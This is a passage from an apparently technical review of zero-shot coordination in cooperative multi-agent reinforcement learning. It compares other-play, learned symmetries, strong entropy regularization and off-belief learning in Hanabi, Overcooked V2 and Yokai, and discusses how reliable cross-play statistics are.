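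The likely reason is that the learned transformations can disrupt conventions that recolouring the cards leaves intact. Swapping two colours exchanges two colour hints, and only 10 of the 190 possible pairs of actions are pairs of colour hints. A random selection of 64 pairs contains three or four of these on average, so most of the 11 transformations probably involve other actions. For example, exchanging a colour hint with a rank hint can disrupt a code in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card". Agents trained with the learned transformations still used conventions. The one with the best cross-play score regularly gave a rank hint to tell its partner to play the fifth card, and did so more consistently than the best agent trained with the true symmetries.

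Averaging over relabelled copies before the test raised the median for the agents with learned transformations a little further, from 22.03 to 22.50 with the true symmetries and to 22.25 with the learned ones. *Expected Return Symmetries* describes this as an improvement for all three groups, but the ordinary agents showed no meaningful change, going from 0.12 to 0.14 with the true symmetries and to 0.10 with the learned ones.

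The comparison shows that learned transformations can help more than a complete list of true ones, but 21.64 is not an especially high score for Hanabi. Off-belief learning had already passed 23 points in cross-play, although it needs a simulator that can restart imagined games. The IPPO baseline could also have been stronger, since Forkel and colleagues later reached 24.45 with the same algorithm by increasing its bonus for random actions.

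### A high price in Overcooked V2

The second large test used Overcooked V2, a revision of the kitchen game in which the cooks do not all have the same information. Each principal trained 12 self-play policies, searched for transformations that made one policy work well with a translated version of another, and kept 16 of them. The search was no longer restricted to swaps of two actions, but it assumed that some of the policies were translations of each other.

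| Training | Self-play | Average cross-play | SP-XP gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 162.33 | 6.74 | 155.59 |
| IPPO + other-play with 16 learned transformations | 27.81 | 15.80 | 12.01 |

The average cross-play score more than doubled, but the self-play score fell by 83 percent. *Expected Return Symmetries* emphasises that the gap between the two scores became much smaller. About 94 percent of that reduction comes from agents doing worse with their own training partners, and the rest from doing better with strangers. Even the improved cross-play score is less than a tenth of what a team that trains together can earn. For an agent that plays with both strangers and its own training partner, the new method would give a higher average score only if more than about 94 percent of its games were with strangers.

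There are two possible explanations for the loss. High scores in the kitchen task may depend on arbitrary conventions, so that no method could do much better with strangers. Or the learned transformations may be too inaccurate, so that the agents train with badly translated partners and learn to attempt very little. In Hanabi, the researchers checked for this second problem by applying the learned transformations to the finished other-play policies, whose other-play score fell only from 23.59 to 23.34. They report no such check for Overcooked V2 and tested only one kitchen layout, so the experiment does not show which explanation is right.

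The method also depends on the policies in the initial pool. If they all happen to share a convention, the search gives no sign that future partners may use a different one. The method considers only one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations, so it does not break the tie between "repeat" and "switch" in the two-lever game.

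## Strong entropy regularization in ordinary training, 2025

Off-belief learning, other-play and population training all add something to self-play, such as a belief model, a list of symmetries or extra partners. In late 2025, researchers found that ordinary self-play can match the best of these methods in Hanabi if developers increase entropy regularization, one of its standard settings. *High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026), the revised account of that work, also proves that strong enough entropy regularization makes an idealised form of training reach the same policy from every starting point.

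The setting is the entropy coefficient α, the weight of a bonus that agents get during training for acting randomly. The entropy of a policy π after history τ is

Ent(π | τ) = − Σ_a π(a | τ) log π(a | τ).

A policy's entropy is zero if the agent always takes the same action, and reaches its maximum, log n, if the agent chooses equally often among n actions. Developers usually include a small entropy bonus so that agents keep exploring. Forkel and colleagues recommend trying much larger entropy coefficients than usual.

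### A game with two risky actions and a safe one

Their first example is a game in which two agents each choose one of three actions at the same time:

| | Partner: first | Partner: second | Partner: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Second** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Third** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Self-play agents learn to coordinate on either the first or the second action, earning a reward of 2. The payoffs don't favour either action, so agents from separate runs choose different actions half the time and average 0 with each other. The third action earns 1 with any partner.

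With the entropy bonus, training can come to rest only where each agent's probabilities satisfy

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(b)/α),

where Q(a) is the average reward for action a with the current partner. Off-belief learning uses the same formula, with beliefs that come from a fixed base policy. Here Q depends on what the partner has actually learned, so the formula can have several solutions. When both agents use the same policy, training settles at these probabilities:

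| Entropy coefficient | First action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.41 |
| 1.2 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.44 |

Each of the first two rows has a mirror image with the two actions swapped, and a run reaches one or the other by chance. The last row has no mirror image. Forkel and colleagues place the threshold between 1.0 and 1.2.

We can find this threshold more exactly by checking whether a small imbalance grows. Suppose the agents choose each risky action with probability p, and one agent then shifts to p + ε for the first and p − ε for the second. The first action now earns its partner 8ε more than the second. By the formula, the reply that best balances reward and entropy is for the partner to shift by about 4pε/α. If this is more than ε, each agent's shift enlarges the other's until they have a convention, and if it is less,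 the imbalance dies out. The two shifts are equal when α = 4p, which gives α ≈ 1.10.

### One policy from every starting point

The theorem extends this to every Dec-POMDP. Each task has a finite threshold, and with any entropy coefficient above it, training converges to the same joint policy from any starting policy. This joint policy is symmetry-equivariant. Two agents trained from different starting policies therefore learn parts of the same joint policy, and their cross-play score equals their self-play score.

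The theorem describes tabular policies, which store a separate adjustable number θ(a | τ) for every action a after every possible history τ, and turn these numbers into probabilities with an exponential formula. It also assumes that training follows the exact direction of improvement continuously instead of taking steps. The proof has four parts:

1. Without rewards, only the bonus matters, and the only resting point is the policy that chooses every available action equally often. Training pulls any nearby policy back to it.
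2. Raising the coefficient has the same effect on the resting points as shrinking the rewards. If the rewards are small enough, they move the resting point slightly but do not create a second one nearby.
3. Far from this point, the bonus outweighs the rewards. In a one-step task with rewards between −1 and 1, for example, any θ below −2/α rises. Every run therefore enters the region around the resting point and then converges to it.
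4. Relabelling a resting point by a symmetry of the task gives another resting point. Since there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

Real training takes steps of finite size, using noisy estimates of the direction. An earlier version of the theorem also covered this kind of training, but Forkel and colleagues withdrew that part in an erratum, though they still conjecture that it is true. Real training also uses neural networks, in which a change made for one situation affects the agent's behaviour in others. The theorem therefore explains why strong entropy regularization might work in Hanabi but does not guarantee that it will.

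The theorem also doesn't guarantee a good policy. With a very large entropy coefficient, agents act almost completely at random, which makes them compatible but useless. The method works only if agents can still learn a useful policy at a coefficient high enough to remove the arbitrary conventions.

### Why the form of the bonus matters

Researchers also use another entropy bonus, the maximum-entropy objective. It adds the entropy of all future choices to the reward, which gives agents a reason to steer towards situations in which they can act randomly. Forkel and colleagues' theorem covers a bonus that affects only the current choice. They construct an example in which the maximum-entropy objective has two incompatible maxima, whatever the entropy coefficient.

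A game with no rewards shows how this can happen. Two agents each pull one of two levers. If they match, each then presses one of ten buttons, none of which does anything. Otherwise, the game ends. Under the maximum-entropy objective, matching lets the agents gain a bonus of 2α log 10, or about 4.6α, by pressing the buttons at random. The bonus for pulling the levers at random is also proportional to α, so raising α doesn't change the relative strength of the two incentives. The agents learn to choose the same lever about 99 percent of the time, and which lever it is depends on the run. With the other kind of bonus, they have no reason to match, so they pull both levers equally often.

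IPPO, the ordinary self-play method in most of Forkel and colleagues' experiments, uses the bonus that affects only the current choice.

### Removing the randomness after training

Agents trained with a large entropy bonus still take bad actions occasionally, which would hurt their play in Hanabi. After training, Forkel and colleagues therefore make each agent always take its most probable action, a step they call greedification. If several actions tie exactly, the agent picks among them at random.

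In the three-action game with a coefficient of 1.2, agents choose the safe third action 44 percent of the time and earn an average payoff of 0.69. After greedification, they always choose it and earn 1. Greedification can even make agents compatible when the coefficient is slightly below the threshold. At 1.05, trained agents still prefer one risky action to the other, but the safe action is the most probable, so greedification selects it.

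Greedification would not help agents trained with a small entropy coefficient, because their most probable actions already follow arbitrary conventions. The entropy bonus has to prevent these conventions from forming during training. Greedification then recovers most of the reward lost to random actions.

### Hanabi with two to five players

Forkel and colleagues trained four IPPO agents with different seeds for each coefficient from 0.01 to 0.10, then trained new sets of agents at the best coefficient, 0.05. Reporting the best of the ten original averages would have favoured a lucky result. They also wrote their own version of off-belief learning for comparison. The split network in the table processes information that all players can see separately from private information.

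| Players | Method | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | IPPO | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | IPPO | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 2 | Off-belief learning, level 6 | – | 24.35 | 24.30 |
| 3 | IPPO | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 3 | IPPO, split network | 0.05 | 24.66 | 24.55 |
| 3 | Off-belief learning, level 4 | – | 24.48 | 24.47 |
| 4 | IPPO | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 4 | IPPO, split network | 0.05 | 24.55 | 24.30 |
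| 5 | IPPO | 0.08 | 23.32 | 21.27 |
| 5 | IPPO, split network | 0.08 | 23.73 | 23.59 |

With two players, raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score by nine points and barely lowered the self-play score. The previous best cross-play scores were 24.30 for two players and 23.02 for three. Forkel and colleagues knew of no published cross-play scores for four or five players.

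IPPO's lead over off-belief learning is small. With three players, off-belief learning beat IPPO with the ordinary network and came within a tenth of a point of IPPO with the split network. But IPPO needs neither a belief model nor a simulator that can restart imagined games. It also needs only 10 billion training steps per run, compared with 35 billion for six levels of off-belief learning.

The five-player score for the ordinary network, 21.27, is based on only five runs. Each player in a cross-play team had to come from a different run, so every team included all five runs, and a single odd run would have lowered every score.

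The gain from raising the coefficient with two players is also uncertain, and could be anything from under two points to nine. A second table in the same paper gives a cross-play score of 22.78 for a coefficient of 0.01, although the stated settings are the same as for the 15.45. Small numbers of runs might explain the difference. With four runs, one that learns an incompatible code affects six of the twelve pairings. If the other six score about 24.5, an average of about 6 in the affected pairings would bring the overall score down to 15.45. But the self-play scores also differ, at 24.51 and 24.18, so the two sets of runs may also have differed in some setting that the paper does not mention.

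### Other settings that self-play does not reveal

The entropy coefficient is not the only setting that matters. IPPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward. A number λ between 0 and 1 controls how far the agent learns from these predictions instead of from what actually happened, with lower values giving the critic more influence. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in off-belief learning.) With the entropy coefficient at 0.05, Forkel and colleagues measured these scores in two-player Hanabi:

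| λ | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.45 | 20.09 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.95 | 24.31 | 24.23 |
| 1 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

Forkel and colleagues attribute the low cross-play scores to errors in the critic. If a critic happens to overrate red hints, the agent gives more of them, which can develop into a convention. Relying on real outcomes avoids this bias, but outcomes vary so much from game to game that the agents learn poorly at λ = 1. They do so in the same way in every run, so the SP-XP gap is still zero.

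Self-play scores at λ = 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 differ by less than a tenth of a point, while cross-play scores range from 8 to 24. A developer who chose λ by self-play score would pick 0.8 and lose eight points in cross-play. With an entropy coefficient of 0.10, the agents were less sensitive to the critic and scored 24.32 in cross-play at λ = 0.8, so a stronger entropy bonus can make up for some of the critic's errors.

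Agents without memory layers, which see only the latest observation and their partner's last action, coordinated much worse with agents from other runs. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such agents need very specialised codes to convey enough information. However, Bard and colleagues had found that Rainbow agents with a similarly short memory learned nearly the same strategy in every run. Whether a short memory leads separate runs to the same conventions therefore seems to depend on the learning method.

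The exact entropy coefficient matters less once it is high enough. Forkel and colleagues paired Hanabi agents trained with different coefficients, and those from the upper part of the range worked together almost perfectly. Developers could therefore agree to use a strong entropy bonus and each choose their own coefficient. This is close to the setting Treutlein and colleagues proposed, in which principals share ideas but not implementation details.

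Each developer can also look for a suitable entropy coefficient alone, by training several runs and raising it until the runs' self-play and cross-play scores match. Developers have to repeat this search for each task, partly because the right coefficient depends on the units of reward. Doubling every payoff in a game doubles the coefficient needed for the scores to match.

### Overcooked and other kitchens

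Forkel and colleagues tested the five standard layouts of the original Overcooked, where both cooks see the whole kitchen. Cross-play scores again approached self-play scores as the entropy coefficient rose, and greedification raised both scores. Cross-play could keep improving up to a coefficient of 0.50, ten times the best value for two-player Hanabi.

Later tests in other environments were less favourable. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* reports that high-entropy IPPO closed the gap in Overcooked V2 only after self-play performance had deteriorated. The gap never fully closed in Level-Based Foraging, where two agents must collect each apple together.

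The problem also remained unsolved in the Card Alignment Game, where two agents point at any of five cards for seven steps and then each secretly choose one, trying to match. The cards are interchangeable, so a good policy for playing with strangers has to use the pointing to settle on one. A bonus for randomness can stop an agent from always choosing the green card, but it doesn't help the agent decide which card to choose instead, and it makes the pointing less informative.

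*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which each agent also receives a private penalty for its own effort. Self-play can then produce a team in which one agent does most of the work and the other free-rides. The free-rider does badly with a new partner who does not make up for its missing effort. In Overcooked and a game of tag, tuning the entropy coefficient did not produce agents that coped reliably with new partners. Qu and colleagues instead train each agent for a partner somewhat less helpful than its current one, so that relying on the partner's effort becomes risky. The theorem does not cover these tasks because it assumes that all agents receive the same reward.

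### When the threshold is too high

Forkel and colleagues also show that their method can fail in very simple games. In their version of the cat-and-dog game, either player can quit for a payoff of 1. Removing the barrier and then naming the pet earns 7, after removing the barrier reduces the payoff by 3. Greedified agents learned to remove the barrier and name the pet at entropy coefficients of 8.1 to 8.5. At 7.5 to 7.9, Alice preferred to remove the barrier, but Bob still attached an arbitrary meaning to the light.

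When Forkel and colleagues raised the cost of removing the barrier to 8, no coefficient worked. Removing it and naming the pet would still earn 2, more than quitting. But at a coefficient of 8, Bob chooses so randomly that he names a pet he can see correctly only 71 percent of the time. He names the wrong one 6 percent of the time and otherwise quits. Alice's options then have these average values:

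| Alice's action | Barrier costs 3 | Barrier costs 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the barrier | 3.8 | −1.2 |
| Quit | 1 | 1 |
| Light on or off | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With the higher cost, Alice learns to quit. Greedification doesn't help, because it makes Bob reliable only after Alice has learned not to depend on him. Bob would be reliable enough for her to prefer the barrier to quitting only at entropy coefficients below about 4, but arbitrary light codes persist up to about 8. Other-play and off-belief learning both find the better policy in this game.

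A similar problem appeared in Yokai, a cooperative memory game used to test coordination between strangers. The gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the entropy coefficient was so high that agents could no longer learn effectively.

Forkel and colleagues conclude that the method suits tasks in which the best symmetry-equivariant policy scores almost as well as the best policy of any kind. Agents in such tasks gain little from arbitrary conventions, so a modest entropy bonus is enough to prevent these conventions. Hanabi seems to be such a task. If conventions would raise the score by much more, a bonus strong enough to prevent them also suppresses useful behaviour.

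### The odd lever again

A second toy game shows a different fault. Two agents each choose one of three actions. If they match, they earn 3 for the first or second action and 2 for the third; otherwise they earn nothing. Strangers should choose the third because it is the only one both can identify. But above the threshold, agents choose all three with nearly equal probability. They are then about equally likely to match on each action, so the third earns less on average and they learn to choose it least often. After greedification, they choose between the first two at random and average 1.5 instead of 2.

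In practice, separate runs would still match only half the time. A trained network almost never gives two actions exactly the same probability, so greedification would pick whichever happened to be slightly more likely.

The ten-lever game has the same structure. With a strong entropy bonus, agents pull every lever about 10 percent of the time, but the odd lever slightly less often because it pays 0.9. Greedification then rules out the odd lever, and agents from different seeds match on one of the other nine levers one time in nine. The method with the record cross-play score in two-player Hanabi therefore fails in the game that Hu and colleagues used to introduce the problem. Forkel and colleagues describe the general limitation as an inability to exploit symmetries. The bonus keeps agents from distinguishing arbitrarily between equivalent actions, but does not lead them to an action that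 stands out because it has no equivalent.

### Plain baselines in earlier comparisons

In *Expected Return Symmetries*, learned transformations raised IPPO's cross-play score in two-player Hanabi from 4.02 to 21.64. Plain IPPO scores even higher with a stronger entropy bonus and its other settings well chosen, so tuning a standard algorithm can matter more than switching to a specialised method.

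The earlier measurements are still valid comparisons of agents trained with similar settings, and learned transformations did help those agents. The agents trained with the true colour symmetries scored 8.61 in the same comparison, but they might also have improved with a stronger entropy bonus, so their score is weak evidence of what other-play can achieve. A fair comparison would tune every method, including ordinary training, for cross-play.

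The case for reassessing the studies of 2020 to 2022 is weaker. Most of their agents, including those in Hu and colleagues' first test of other-play, learned the values of actions and then chose the action with the highest value. Such methods have no entropy bonus to increase, and the theorem does not apply to them. Their low scores remain evidence about those methods, though not about self-play in general. Training details affected the specialised methods too. Forkel and colleagues' version of off-belief learning scored 24.30 in two-player cross-play at level 5, compared with 23.76 for level 4 in the original paper, so a lead of half a point in Hanabi may reflect better training rather than a better method.

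Plain IPPO also did well in another environment, HeMAC. In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025), it generalised about as well as RPT, a more complex training scheme meant to prepare agents for new teammates.

### Did ties cause other-play's gap in Hanabi?

Treutlein and colleagues suspected that other-play agents scored badly with each other in Hanabi because several incompatible policies tie for the highest other-play value, as "repeat" and "switch" do in the two-stage lever game. Self-play with a strong entropy bonus now produces agents that score nearly as well with agents from other seeds as with their own training partners, without a tie-breaking rule. This result does not establish that Hanabi has no such ties.

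The new scores make it less likely that the other-play agents of 2020 had settled on several policies that all reached the highest other-play value. No algorithm can score above that value in the label-free coordination problem. If IPPO's training favours no labels, its cross-play score of 24.45 is also its label-free score, so the highest other-play value in two-player Hanabi must be at least 24.45. The 2020 agents scored only 23.93 with their own partners, so their policies were apparently at least half a point below the maximum. Relabelling still cannot remove their incompatible codes, but incomplete training seems to have been part of the problem.

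Better training might have brought all the runs to one policy, or to several that tie. Forkel and colleagues did not test this, because they trained no other-play agents. Success with an entropy bonus does not rule out several tied policies, because the bonus can itself favour one convention over another. For example, agents that often act at random during training benefit from signals that still work when a partner makes mistakes.

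In the two-stage lever game, the entropy bonus does not break the tie between repeating and switching levers. At any coefficient above 1, agents pull the levers at random in both rounds and earn 0 on average, while other-play agents that share a habit earn 1/2. Making the policies greedy does not help, because chance then decides whether each agent repeats or switches. A direct test in Hanabi would be to train many other-play agents with a strong entropy bonus, group them by the conventions they learn, and check whether the groups have equal scores but fail to coordinate with each other.

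## What tests across random seeds measure, 2020 to 2026

Most published cross-play scores come from agents that share everything except a random seed. The original aim was broader, to get independently built agents to work together, and in the stricter setting of Treutlein and colleagues the principals may not even share code. From 2022 on, researchers checked how well scores between seeds predict success with other partners. Some examined how papers calculate the scores, and others changed the game, the code or the partners.

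### Reading a cross-play matrix

Papers usually report the average of the off-diagonal entries in a cross-play matrix, which are the scores of players from different training runs. Very different matrices can have the same average. In Hanabi, an average of 12 points could mean that every pair scores about 12, or that half the pairs score 24 and the other half lose all their lives and score 0.

The pattern of scores in the matrix helps distinguish these cases. In the cat-and-dog game, where self-play runs settle on one of two opposite light codes, the matrix looks like an irregular checkerboard. Sorting the runs by code gathers the high scores into two square blocks along the diagonal. A run that coordinates with no other run produces a low row and a low column, except for the high self-play score where they cross. If only the row is low, the run's first player does poorly with partners from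 other runs, but its second player does not.

### Error bars when every run meets every other

A standard error estimates how much an average would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. The usual formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of their number. This is correct only if the scores are independent, and the scores in a cross-play matrix are not, because pairings share runs. Eight runs give 56 pairings, counting both orders of play, but each run takes part in 14, so a run that trains badly by chance affects a quarter of the scores.

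Suppose seven of eight Hanabi runs score 24 with each other, while the eighth scores 0 with all of them. The average can come from all 56 pairings, or from four separate pairs that use each run once:

| Scores used | Scores of 24 | Scores of 0 | Average | Standard error by the usual formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 pairings | 42 | 14 | 18 | 1.4 |
| Four separate pairs | 3 | 1 | 18 | 6 |

One bad run has lowered the average by a quarter. If each new run has a one in eight chance of being incompatible with all the others, about a third of all sets of eight runs would contain no bad run and average 24, and about a quarter would contain at least two and average below 13. Both averages fall outside the range of 15 to 21 that the first standard error suggests for a repeat.

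Forkel and colleagues point out that the average over all pairings is correct in the long run, but its error bar is wrong. For a reliable error bar, they propose using each run in only one team. In a two-player game, researchers train 2k runs, divide them into k pairs, and average each pair's score over both orders of play. If s is the standard deviation of these k scores, the standard error is s/√k. An n-player game requires n runs for each team.

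Using separate teams requires a lot of computation. Forkel and colleagues did so to compare entropy coefficients, but returned to the usual formula for their record Hanabi scores, partly to match earlier papers and partly to save computation. A single two-player run took more than 40 hours on one graphics processor, and a run of off-belief learning took more than 240 hours.

The record of 24.45 points, up from 24.30, comes from four runs with a stated standard error of 0.02. If runs differ only slightly in how well they play with agents from other runs, the correct standard error is perhaps twice as large, which is still small compared with the 0.15-point improvement. Rare failures are a greater concern, because a sample of four runs may not include one. If one run in eight were incompatible with the rest, more than half of all sets of four would include no incompatible run.

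### Unfamiliar situations in Overcooked

A low cross-play score also does not show why the agents failed. Their conventions may clash, or there may be a simpler problem: a partner's harmless habits lead an agent into situations it never encountered in training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between these two causes.

A variant of the cat-and-dog game demonstrates the simpler problem. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights either an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb, depending on the pet, so Bob can name the pet from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses. Agents from ten self-play runs still failed when paired across runs, because each Bob had learned to read only the bulbs his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random succeeded with every partner.

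Gessler and colleagues tested whether Overcooked has the same problem. They let agents from ten runs play together, saved every tenth game state, and started further self-play from these states. They repeated this ten times during training. The agents therefore practised in situations created by partners from other runs without training with those partners.

| Kitchen layout | Self-play | Cross-play | Self-play with extra starting states | Cross-play with extra starting states |
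|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two of the five layouts had no initial gap. In the other three, the extra starting states removed a little over half of the combined gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar situations cause most of the gap and that Overcooked is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. This is convincing for Forced Coordination, where only a few points of the gap remain, but less so for Coordination Ring, where 71 points remain. The procedure helps diagnose the gap, but separate developers could not use it as a training method because every run learns from states that the other runs produced.

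The result affects how to interpret earlier Overcooked studies, including those that trained with varied populations. More varied partners also create more varied situations, so a higher score may have little to do with conventions. The strong entropy bonus that closed the gap in these layouts may have worked partly for this reason, since agents that often act at random encounter more situations.

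### Kitchens that require communication

In Overcooked V2, Gessler and colleagues limited how far each cook can see and added recipes that change at random. In the layouts designed to test coordination, only one cook can see which recipe the customer wants, so the cooks have to communicate. These layouts are of three kinds:

- **Grounded Coordination** extends the cat-and-dog game. The informed cook can pay to press a button that shows the recipe to both, or can signal for free, for example by putting an ingredient on a counter.
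- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no such button, but the cooks learn whether each delivery was correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code during play.
- **Demo Cook** has neither button nor feedback. The informed cook has to show the recipe by starting to cook it.

The table shows results for the simpler layout of each kind, averaged over ten seeds. Wrong deliveries lose points, so scores can be negative. Fictitious Co-Play, in the last column, is a form of population training.

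| Layout | Self-play agents with their own partners | Self-play agents in cross-play | Extra starting states, cross-play | Other-play, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation | 145 | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Demo Cook | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

Extra starting states no longer solve the problem in the first two layouts, so the new kitchens test more than familiarity. Demo Cook is a partial exception because the extra states helped far more there than other-play did. Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in Grounded Coordination, where paying for the button corresponds to removing the barrier, but did not test it. They expected it to do poorly in Test-Time Protocol Formation, which requires agents to adapt to each other during play.

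### Yokai

Unlike the old Overcooked, Hanabi requires communication, but the best methods now score so close to the maximum that they are hard to tell apart. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues therefore turned another cooperative card game into a benchmark in *The Yōkai Learning Environment* (2026).

In the recommended version, nine cards of three colours lie face down, and two players try to gather each colour into a connected group. On each turn, a player looks at two cards in private, moves one card, and then either turns over a hint card or places one on the board. If you remember that a card is blue, and your partner looks at two other cards and moves one of them next to it, the moved card is probably blue too. Hint cards may show several colours, and players may put them on cards whose colour they don't show, so hints are less reliable than in Hanabi.

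A player may also end the game at the start of a turn. If the groups are complete, the team earns 5 points for each hint card still face down, 2 for each one turned over but not placed, and 1 for each correct hint. It loses 1 point for each wrong hint. A two-player team has four hint cards, so a team that uses them all earns at most 4 points, and almost all the possible reward comes from stopping early. If the groups are incomplete, the team earns nothing or loses a few points. Stopping early is therefore worthwhile only if players can infer the colours of cards they haven't seen.

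Ruhdorfer and colleagues trained twelve runs of each method. They kept showing agents the colour of any card the agents had already looked at, so that memory would not affect the comparison.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 7.5 ± 0.3 | 1.6 ± 0.2 |
| IPPO with strong entropy bonus | 7.5 ± 0.1 | 4.1 ± 0.8 |
| Other-play | 6.6 ± 0.2 | 4.8 ± 0.1 |
| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 4.8 ± 0.2 | 2.5 ± 0.3 |

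Five people who played 25 games without the memory aid averaged 5.7, which is only a rough guide. With three players, agents trained with a strong entropy bonus ended the game on the first move and scored 0.9, both with the partners they had trained with and with agents from other seeds. In the original game with sixteen cards, IPPO scored zero even in self-play.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues stress that the ranking reverses. In Hanabi, the strong entropy bonus comes first, off-belief learning second and other-play last. In Yokai, other-play comes first and off-belief learning last. The standard errors only partly support this, since other-play is clearly ahead of off-belief learning in Yokai, but its lead of 0.7 over the entropy bonus is smaller than the bonus's standard error of 0.8. Still, a method that nearly solves Hanabi can do badly in another game. Yokai is particularly difficult for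 off-belief learning because the belief model must rely on unreliable hints and each imagined game must run for more steps before the agent acts again.

### Changing the code as well as the seed

A direct test of label-free training would have several teams implement the same method independently. Wolski and colleagues approximated this in August 2026 by varying one program. They trained other-play agents on Yokai with IPPO, using three kinds of network and two entropy coefficients. They then varied other details known to affect IPPO, including the starting weights, the number of hidden layers, the learning-rate schedule and the weight given to future rewards.

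This gave 22 implementations with eight seeds each, or 176 policies. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 implementations with an average self-play score below 5. The other 11, all of which used networks with memory, produced these cross-play scores:

| Partners | Average cross-play | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seed | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

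Changing the code as well as the seed barely lowered the score further than changing the seed alone. The two intervals do not rule out a true further loss of up to about a third of a point, or 7 percent. Wolski and colleagues conclude that, for other-play, pairing different seeds is a reasonable substitute for pairing different implementations.

They followed Forkel and colleagues in letting each policy play only one partner from each implementation. Wolski and colleagues warn that the usual scheme, in which every seed meets every other, gives weak seeds too much influence. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weak and would appear in 36 of the 56 pairings under that scheme. Random pairs that share no seeds would include the weak ones just as often on average, so they improve only the error bar. Each policy still meets one partner from each of the ten other implementations,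 so these scores are not fully independent and the narrower interval in the table may be too narrow.

The filter on self-play is defensible, since a developer would notice an agent that fails with its own training partner and wouldn't pair it with unfamiliar agents. But the filter removed half the implementations, presumably including some of the most unusual ones, so the result applies only to those that work in self-play.

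All the versions also came from one group, which leaves out the decisions that separate teams are most likely to make differently. Other-play requires a list of symmetries, and Yokai has at least two kinds, since one can swap the colours or rotate the board. Ruhdorfer and colleagues measured what happens when developers use only one kind:

| Symmetries used in training | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
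| Colours and rotations | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Rotations only | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Colours only | 7.6 | 2.1 |

A team that knew other-play from Hanabi might well consider only colour symmetries. Its agents would have the best self-play score of the three and coordinate worst with agents from other seeds. Wolski and colleagues do not include the choice of symmetries in their list of details. They also tested only one method in one environment, and mention off-belief learning and Q-learning as cases still to examine.

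### Agents with different models of the task

Even the 22 implementations all trained on the same game, whereas in practice separate developers would also build different simulators. *Noisy ZSC* (Anwar, Wan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of the problem that allows for this, and *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* developed it with further experiments a year later. In this version, each agent receives its own inaccurate description of the task, but all the agents know how likely each task is and how the errors arise.

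A game with two players and three levers shows the difficulty. Each lever's value is random, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and each player sees every value with a random error. If both pull the same lever, they earn its true value, and otherwise they lose 2. If the true values are 6, 5 and 3, one player might see 6.4, 4.8 and 3.1 while the other sees 5.2, 5.9 and 2.7. If each then pulls the lever that looks best, they choose different levers and lose 2.

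This problem becomes an ordinary Dec-POMDP if one treats the true task as part of the hidden state and each agent's description of it as a private observation. Existing methods then apply without changes. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* used other-play for the lever games and population training for two grid worlds where partners differ in speed or in how far they can see.

The most informative results come from a lever game with 16 rounds, in which each player sees the other's previous choice. Agents trained with one fixed level of error in how they saw the levers' values coordinated well with separately trained partners that had the same level of error. When one partner saw the values much more accurately than the other, the team did only as well as if both had the less accurate view. Agents trained with many levels of error did much better. When one saw the values with an error of standard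 deviation 5 and its partner saw them exactly, the team scored nearly as well as two fully informed players, presumably because the first agent learned to follow the second.

A test that changed only the seed would have missed this weakness, because partners from the same kind of training run have the same level of error. The broader training helped little when only one of the two agents had it. The method seems to tolerate some mistaken assumptions, since agents still coordinated well in the 16-round game with only a rough estimate of their partner's error.

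### Partners trained by other algorithms

In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) dropped the assumption that partners use the same algorithm. They collected 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had every agent play 2,500 games with every other, about 41 million games in all. Their method, also called Any-Play, trains two agents with different roles. The first agent receives a random number at the start of each game, and both earn a bonus if the second can guess the number from how the first plays. The first agent therefore develops many styles of play, and the second learns to recognise and respond to them. Only the second agent is tested.

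The last column of the table shows scores with agents from three ordinary self-play methods:

| Method | Own partner | Other seeds | Other algorithms | Ordinary self-play agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD + other-play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
| SAD + auxiliary task | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD + auxiliary task + other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
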